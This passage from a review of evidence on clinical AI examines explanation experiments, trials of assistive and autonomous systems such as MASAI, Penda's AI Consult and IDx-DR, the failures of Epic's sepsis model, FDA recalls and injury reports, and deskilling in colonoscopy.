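Trusting the AI more can reduce physicians' total mistakes without helping them catch the AI's errors. If these rates held for 1,000 X-rays and the AI was wrong about 50 of them, physicians shown comparison images would make about 140 mistakes after correct advice and 37 after wrong advice. Physicians shown boxes would make about 68 and 38. The boxes would prevent about 70 mistakes, all on X-rays where the AI's advice was correct.

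Prinster and colleagues also displayed a confidence level with each piece of advice. Radiologists benefited more from boxes than from comparison images only when the stated confidence was low. The other physicians benefited more from boxes only when it was high. The researchers had chosen the confidence levels at random, so a low level did not signal an error. The experiment shows that physicians respond to stated confidence, but not whether an accurate measure of confidence would help them catch mistakes. It also had no group without explanations.

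Other experiments have compared AI with and without explanations, and their results vary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found a larger benefit among radiologists looking for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The explanations may have helped radiologists reject some of the AI's false alarms, but the totals don't separate these from false alarms that radiologists raised against correct advice.

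Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own rather than planted by the researchers. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

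When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of assessments with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. GPT-4 also gave the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases in the reasoning format, compared with 75% in the diagnosis-only format, so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format.

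The list of five diagnoses, which was meant to keep doctors open to alternatives, did worst on this measure. Radiologists accepted its first suggestion in 80.0% of assessments in which that suggestion and its explanation were both wrong. As with the options in the sepsis experiment, a list that seems to present the possibilities evenly can still lead a doctor to the wrong one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, found the same pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Users' expertise may also matter. In the dermatology experiments in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations from language models increased automation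 bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

This may be partly because clinicians don't often use explanations to check the AI's advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it barely more when its reasons matched their own (a correlation of 0.087, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

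The experiments give little reason to expect explanations to increase the share of AI errors that clinicians catch. When explanations improve accuracy, it seems to be mainly because clinicians accept correct advice more often. An explanation may still help a clinician catch an error if it points to something she can check herself. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* could compare a highlighted tumour with the scan, but they couldn't use the highlighting to check how the AI had staged the cancer.

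## Clinical trials of supporting and autonomous systems

A clinical trial of an AI system compares the results of real patient care with and without it. If researchers randomly assign enough patients, the two groups should be alike in every other way. A clear difference in their health is then evidence of the AI's effect, even if nobody can explain any of its outputs.

A clinical trial provides evidence only for the software version tested and the way staff used it. If patients do well in a trial where a radiologist reads every scan with a program's help, the result doesn't show how they would do after a software update or without the radiologist.

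### How many trials test autonomous systems

Most registered studies of clinical AI do not use its output in patient care. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* sorts its 8,532 studies by how close they come to affecting treatment. In 3,259 (38%), researchers test the AI on existing data, and in another 1,802 they run it silently on live data. Clinicians receive the AI's advice in 3,368. On a separate scale of autonomy, 184 studies reach the top level, where software adjusts treatment without a person having to review each decision.

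Of those 184 studies, 125 are about controlling blood glucose in diabetes, usually with software that reads a sensor and sets the insulin dose. Ten are about anaesthesia or sedation, and others are about breathing support, blood-pressure drugs or nerve stimulation. In these tasks, the software receives continuous measurements that show whether the last dose was too high or too low, whereas a program that misses a cancer gets no such feedback.

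The count probably leaves out most studies of autonomous diagnosis, since programs such as LumineticsCore don't adjust treatment. It is also approximate, because a language model assigned the labels from registry entries. Many of the studies are too small to show much about safety. The median enrolment is 193 people, and fewer than a third of the studies randomise participants.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

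The largest of the trials discussed here, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested an assistive system. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. For half the women in the trial, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped them detect suspicious areas, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

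*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, in which the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women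 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise, so the result narrowly met this criterion. A rise of 18% would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The trial shows that radiologists can do far less reading without many more interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

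Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures are less impressive than they look, because they follow from

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Sensitivity with AI is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the gain. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm if left undetected. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks most of the extra detections were beneficial, because the cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small tumours may also be the most likely to be harmless, so the lower number of large interval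 cancers in the AI group (38 compared with 48) is better evidence of benefit. The researchers present that comparison as descriptive only.

All these results were obtained with Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A hospital that installs version 2.1 will therefore send a different set of women to double reading. The change is probably an improvement, but the MASAI trial didn't test it.

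*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, used in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had been concerned. This saves less work than MASAI's method, but a missing AI mark, which may have misled readers in the Nottingham experiment, can't influence the first two readings.

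### A language model that checks notes in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi have tested an assistive language model twice. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. As an officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal. They must open a red one, but they don't have to change anything in response.

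*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinical officers. For the others, the tool ran in the background without showing them its output. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The AI group had one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

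The physicians rated only the notes. Because the tool asks officers for missing details, it could improve a note without improving the care it records, and the largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff helped write the paper and chose the physicians.

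A partly different team, still including Penda staff, then ran the randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

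Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment makes sense because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the controls. If treatment fails more often at that clinic, the raw totals are biased against the AI. But the result changed direction after adjustment, which makes it weak evidence of benefit.

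The trial was too small to be conclusive, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some officers in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red signals in the first place, so former users may have kept some of the benefit.

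Any benefit from the tool depends on how the officer responds to it. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda officer, told Michigan Public about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home. A yellow signal pointed out the raised heart rate recorded in his notes. She then listened to his chest, which the software could not do, and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Officers also failed to follow some good advice. In the trial's sample of 1,000 red alerts, the panel thought the officer's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

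### The IDx-DR pivotal trial

The main trial of an autonomous diagnostic system measured its accuracy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, at ten US primary care practices on 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The system had to detect disease that was more than mild, including swelling at the centre of the retina. Its maker, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

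Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. The software checked two pictures of each eye and prompted staff to take new ones if the quality was poor. After three failed attempts, staff gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. About a quarter of patients needed the drops.

Certified photographers then examined the same patients with better equipment. They took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, as well as a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. For the 819 patients with a complete result from both, the counts were:

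| | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Partway through the trial, the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes, who are more likely to have retinopathy. After a statistical correction for this, specificity was 90.7%, and sensitivity was 87.2%. Abràmoff and colleagues state that these results exceeded preset goals of 82.5% for specificity and 85% for sensitivity. However, the formal test was whether specificity was above 77.5% and sensitivity above 75%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial established that the system detects more than 75% of cases, but not more than 85%.

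The software produced a usable result for 819 of the 852 patients whom the experts had graded, or 96.1%. Of the 33 with unusable photographs, 10 had the disease. A clinic therefore has to refer such patients to a specialist. Without these referrals, screening would detect 173 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 83%.

Nobody reviewed the software's diagnoses, so the trial measured the software's accuracy on its own. But clinic staff never saw the diagnoses and no patient's care depended on them, so the trial can't show whether patients would act on a result or whether fewer would lose their sight.

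Later changes required new tests. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor that works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes only one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. The maker ran another prospective study, at eight practices, instead of relying on the 2018 results. Other companies have tested their systems in the same way. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, again with a reading centre as the standard.

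### Access and productivity

Later trials did let autonomous software affect care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

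Patients in the AI group received the software's diagnoses on the spot without a clinician's approval, so the software was unsupervised up to that point. The group's perfect completion rate isn't surprising, because the patients were already at the clinic when staff photographed their eyes. A camera in the same room and a remote human reader might have achieved a similar rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the software only for people aged 22 or older.

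Of the 25 patients whom the software diagnosed with eye disease, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but a young person who has just been told she has eye disease has a stronger reason to go than one who needs a routine check. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, so about 15 of the 25 probably had no disease.

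A trial in Rwanda made a fairer comparison, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. All 275 randomised patients had met the software's criteria for referral. Of those who received the AI's result immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Getting the result immediately seems to increase attendance, and waiting for a human check would remove that advantage.

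In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days when an eye clinic in Bangladesh would use an AI's diagnoses. On those days, patients whom the AI cleared could go home without seeing a specialist, and the specialists saw the others. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on control days.

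Specialists saw about 1.12 people with diabetes an hour on both AI days (858 people in 763 hours) and control days (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain came from 331 patients who completed their visit with the AI alone. These patients received fully autonomous care and bore its risk. The trial's accuracy estimates (93.9% sensitivity and 84.0% specificity) imply that about six of them had eye disease that the software missed, and the main outcome still counted their visits as completed.

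### Treatment decisions

Trials of autonomous treatment outside glucose control are rare. Although Utah is already piloting AI that renews prescriptions, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing (*The Clinician's Veto*, 2026). In that trial, an algorithm called daGOAT analysed laboratory results and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug for graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body. A physician could veto the prescription, so the prescribing wasn't truly unsupervised.

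When doctors can veto a system's prescriptions, the system is assistive in practice if a doctor must review each prescription before it takes effect. If prescriptions go ahead unless a doctor objects, the system acts autonomously, though the doctor may still stop its worst mistakes. In both cases, patients' results reflect the algorithm and the doctor together, so they don't show how the algorithm would perform alone.

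*The Clinical Trial Pipeline* singles out a registered trial in which software adjusts the dose of a sedative during surgical abortions, while experienced anaesthetists sedate the control group. No anaesthetist takes part in the software's dosing decisions. Whether that counts as unsupervised care depends on who is watching and how quickly they can take over.

### Differences in trial design

The two kinds of trial have mostly measured different things:

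| Trial | Compared with | Main outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (assistive) | Two radiologists | Interval cancers | About 2 years |
| Kenya, randomised (assistive) | Officers without AI | Treatment failure | 14 days |
| IDx-DR (autonomous) | Expert reading centre | Accuracy | None |
| Youth eye exams (autonomous) | Referral to a specialist | Completed exam | 6 months |
| Bangladesh (autonomous) | Specialist sees everyone | Visits per hour | Clinic day |

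The IDx-DR trial has the best reference standard. Every patient had the expert examination regardless of the software's result, so the researchers could count the cases it missed. In MASAI, women whose screening looked normal had no further tests, so the researchers could count a missed cancer only if it was diagnosed later. In the Kenyan study, the reviewers of documentation had little more than the notes to judge from.

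MASAI and the Kenyan trial have better comparators because they include patients who received the care they would have had without AI. The IDx-DR trial had no such group. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists detected only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard, but those specialists examined different patients under different conditions. The Bangladesh paper overstates the evidence in saying that the AI has proved much more accurate than human specialists, because the 2018 IDx-DR trial didn't test specialists.

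None of these trials provides much evidence about rare harms. If a system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial with 819 patients would have a 44% chance of including no such case. The IDx-DR trial had only 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The software missed one of them, and the confidence interval allows for a true miss rate of up to 14%. In Kenya, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the result is compatible with the tool almost doubling the odds of such an event.

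Follow-up matters more for autonomous systems, because their most serious errors are often telling patients with a disease that they are healthy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that autonomous eye software refers patients to specialists instead of making a final diagnosis. Specialists therefore check its positive results but not its negative ones. ChestLink likewise reports normal chest X-rays without human review. A trial that counted only the reports ChestLink completed would look successful even if some of the "normal" X-rays showed cancer. To find those cases, researchers would have to follow the patients or have radiologists reread their images.

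### From assistive to autonomous use, and back

MASAI's good results don't justify letting Transpara clear mammograms alone. In the trial, a radiologist read every examination with a score from 1 to 9. In the Norwegian comparison, version 1.7 gave those scores to 12.9% of the cancers found by screening. At MASAI's detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, that would be about eight cancers per 10,000 women screened. A hospital could limit the risk by letting the software clear only the lowest scores, but it would need a new trial to learn how many cancers the software would miss.

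The Kenyan trial does not justify autonomous use either. Its panel considered 42 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial's reassuring safety record comes from a system in which officers were free to reject such advice, so software that carried out its own recommendations would need separate safety evidence.

Evidence that software is accurate on its own doesn't show that a clinician will do well with it. Suppose a family doctor had to approve each IDx-DR diagnosis but couldn't grade the photographs herself. If she dismissed a random tenth of the 238 positive results because the patient's sight seemed fine, she would prevent about 6 unnecessary referrals but miss about 17 more patients with the disease. Her review would lower sensitivity from 87% to 79%.

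Clinicians at Penda also ignored good advice. During the first month of the 2025 rollout, managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. Yet officers who saw the alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as officers who didn't. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the officers, showed each officer how their record compared with their peers', and praised those who used the tool well. Uncorrected red alerts became substantially less common. The randomised trial added no such incentives, so its result may reflect how a clinic introduces the software as much as the quality of GPT-4o's advice.

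## Records of systems in routine use

Hospital records can cover far more patients than a trial. A trial the size of IDx-DR's could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. For their 2026 study of Epic's sepsis alert, Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 hospital encounters, which would include about 227 such cases. The records also show how staff use software when no research team is coaching them.

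Records of routine use reveal a harm only if someone recognised it and wrote it down, and they often lack a comparison group. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, an Epic spokesperson says that sepsis deaths at the health system Prisma Health fell by 22% after it began using the company's model. The model may have caused the drop, but staff may also have been paying more attention to sepsis at the time, or the later patients may have been less ill.

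### The first large test of Epic's sepsis model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone had adequately evaluated it, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model came with the record system that many hospitals already used, and Healthcare Innovation quotes the researchers as blaming its spread on this ease of integration and on loose federal regulation. Financial incentives may also have contributed, as Becker's reports that the news site STAT found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms.

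The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, their figures imply these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. Most of the 843 correct alerts were of little use because clinicians gave those patients antibiotics promptly anyway. The other 183 were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time, so the model produced about 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped.

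Epic told TechTarget that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed, that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold flagged too many patients. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The complaint about tuning is fairer, but it implies that hospitals shouldn't have relied on the model without tuning it first. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that Epic also objected that the researchers had ignored two published studies of the model.

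### Alerts that followed the doctor's suspicion

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although an alert is most useful when they haven't recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

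Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
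| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Any of these orders counted as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

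The antibiotics among the model's inputs probably explain only part of the fall. Any model has less information about a patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so more than half of its loss might have occurred even if it hadn't used orders as inputs.

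### What opacity contributed

This failure had almost nothing to do with complexity. Version 1 was a weighted sum, and Epic says administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. A doctor reading the formula might have noticed antibiotics on the list and asked why a warning of sepsis should depend on treatment for it, much as doctors noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. But she couldn't have learned from the formula that the model would miss two-thirds of cases. That required comparing scores with outcomes in patient records, which each customer hospital had for its own patients.

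Secrecy probably did more damage. Outside researchers couldn't read the formula, and Epic didn't name the three health organisations whose data it had used to develop the model. If the company had published its definition of onset, critics could have objected before hundreds of hospitals started using the model. Even so, the Michigan researchers discovered the problem by using the scores and the patients' records, without needing to know how the model calculated the scores. The main cause was that hospitals used the model for years without testing it on their own patients.

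### The replacement

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Development began four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced it. Epic adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis. It recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

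Wong and colleagues (2026) ran both versions at four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Nobody can follow version 2 by hand, but its scores add to what doctors already know. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

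The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The higher figure credits the model for a high score at any time before sepsis begins. The lower figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

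All four health systems in the 2026 study had retrained version 2 on their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that does not retrain it. The researchers did not examine whether fewer patients died. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out.

### How many hospitals check their models

About 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, according to an analysis summarised by the University of Minnesota. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive reports that about 79% got models from the company that supplied their record system, and that hospitals that built their own were more likely to test them. This is worrying because a hospital that buys a model knows less about how its maker developed it.

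More recent figures look better. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains*, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. But fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, and one that had tested a single model out of 20 could still be counted. The answers were also self-reported, and a "yes" could mean a thorough validation or a brief look at the vendor's report.

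### Drift

Few hospitals or researchers have documented a clinical model getting worse in use. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a STAT analysis that found the predictive value of Epic's sepsis algorithm had dropped significantly over time. The short Boston study of version 2 found no drift. The scarcity of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because a hospital that tests a model once or never can't notice a decline.

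Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which Epic's model ranked patients about as well whether or not they had Covid-19, but raised alerts at very different rates in the two groups. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC during the pandemic would have missed the change in the number of alerts its nurses handled.

The alerts can also distort the records that researchers use to check them. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and there were signs of organ failure. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, those orders can cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched to version 2, which suggests the effect was small. But the same hospitals had been getting alerts from version 1, so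 their earlier rates may already have included this effect.

### Recalls of authorised devices

Hospitals keep records, and the FDA also lists recalls, in which a company removes or corrects a faulty product. For software, the correction may be only an update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined recalls of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, though this may overstate how early faults usually appear, because devices authorised in mid-2024 had no time for a late recall before the researchers counted.

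Tinglong Dai, who led a study of device recalls, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Devices that were not recalled might also have lacked trials, but the study found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that recalls among 903 devices were associated with missing public information about clinical studies, though a company may have done a study that the public record doesn't describe. They also estimated that devices with use-related problems had 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes the possibility of no increase.

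Neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented a recall, because companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways. A recall can be a good sign, because someone was looking for faults and acted on one. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in Dai's study.

Recall records also omit much clinical AI, since many of the models hospitals use are not regulated as medical devices. They do not include Epic's first sepsis model, one of the best-documented failures of clinical AI. Hundreds of hospitals had that model years before the FDA cleared any AI tool for detecting sepsis. That clearance went to another company in 2024, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

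### Injuries reported after surgery

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In February 2026, a Reuters investigation drew attention to reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine-learning software to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

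After 2021 there were roughly nine times as many reports a year, but the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation stayed the same. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored.

Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them argues that the product was safer before the change. Reuters says in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that it could not verify the allegations. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra said that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

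Integra is right that the reports don't establish what caused an injury. Reuters itself notes that they may be incomplete and that the FDA doesn't intend them to determine causes. If a surgeon injures an artery because the screen shows an instrument in the wrong place, the algorithm may have miscalculated, but a sensor may also have slipped or someone may have set the system up badly. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the software version, the patient's scan, the position on the screen and the instrument's true position at that moment. The person who reports the injury may have none of this information. The reports also don't rule out the algorithm as a cause.

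A log of the algorithm's inputs and outputs might fill this gap, but an explanation of how the algorithm works would not. The investigator could use the log to rerun the case with and without the machine-learning software and compare the two positions. Wrongly reassuring diagnoses are even less likely to appear in the FDA's files. If an autonomous system clears a patient and she falls ill a year later, her doctor may not connect the illness with the software.

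### Colonoscopy without the AI

AI can also affect patients whose procedures don't use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes how the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the software. The researchers compared only unassisted colonoscopies from before and after the software was introduced.

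The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

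Every procedure in the "before" group came from an earlier period, so this isn't a randomised comparison despite the random assignment. The study also had no group of centres that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been busier. The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

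If AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, and so searched less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues describe a negative effect on behaviour. Whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits matters to a hospital, because lost skill requires practice, whereas doctors who search less carefully might improve as soon as someone shows them their detection rates.

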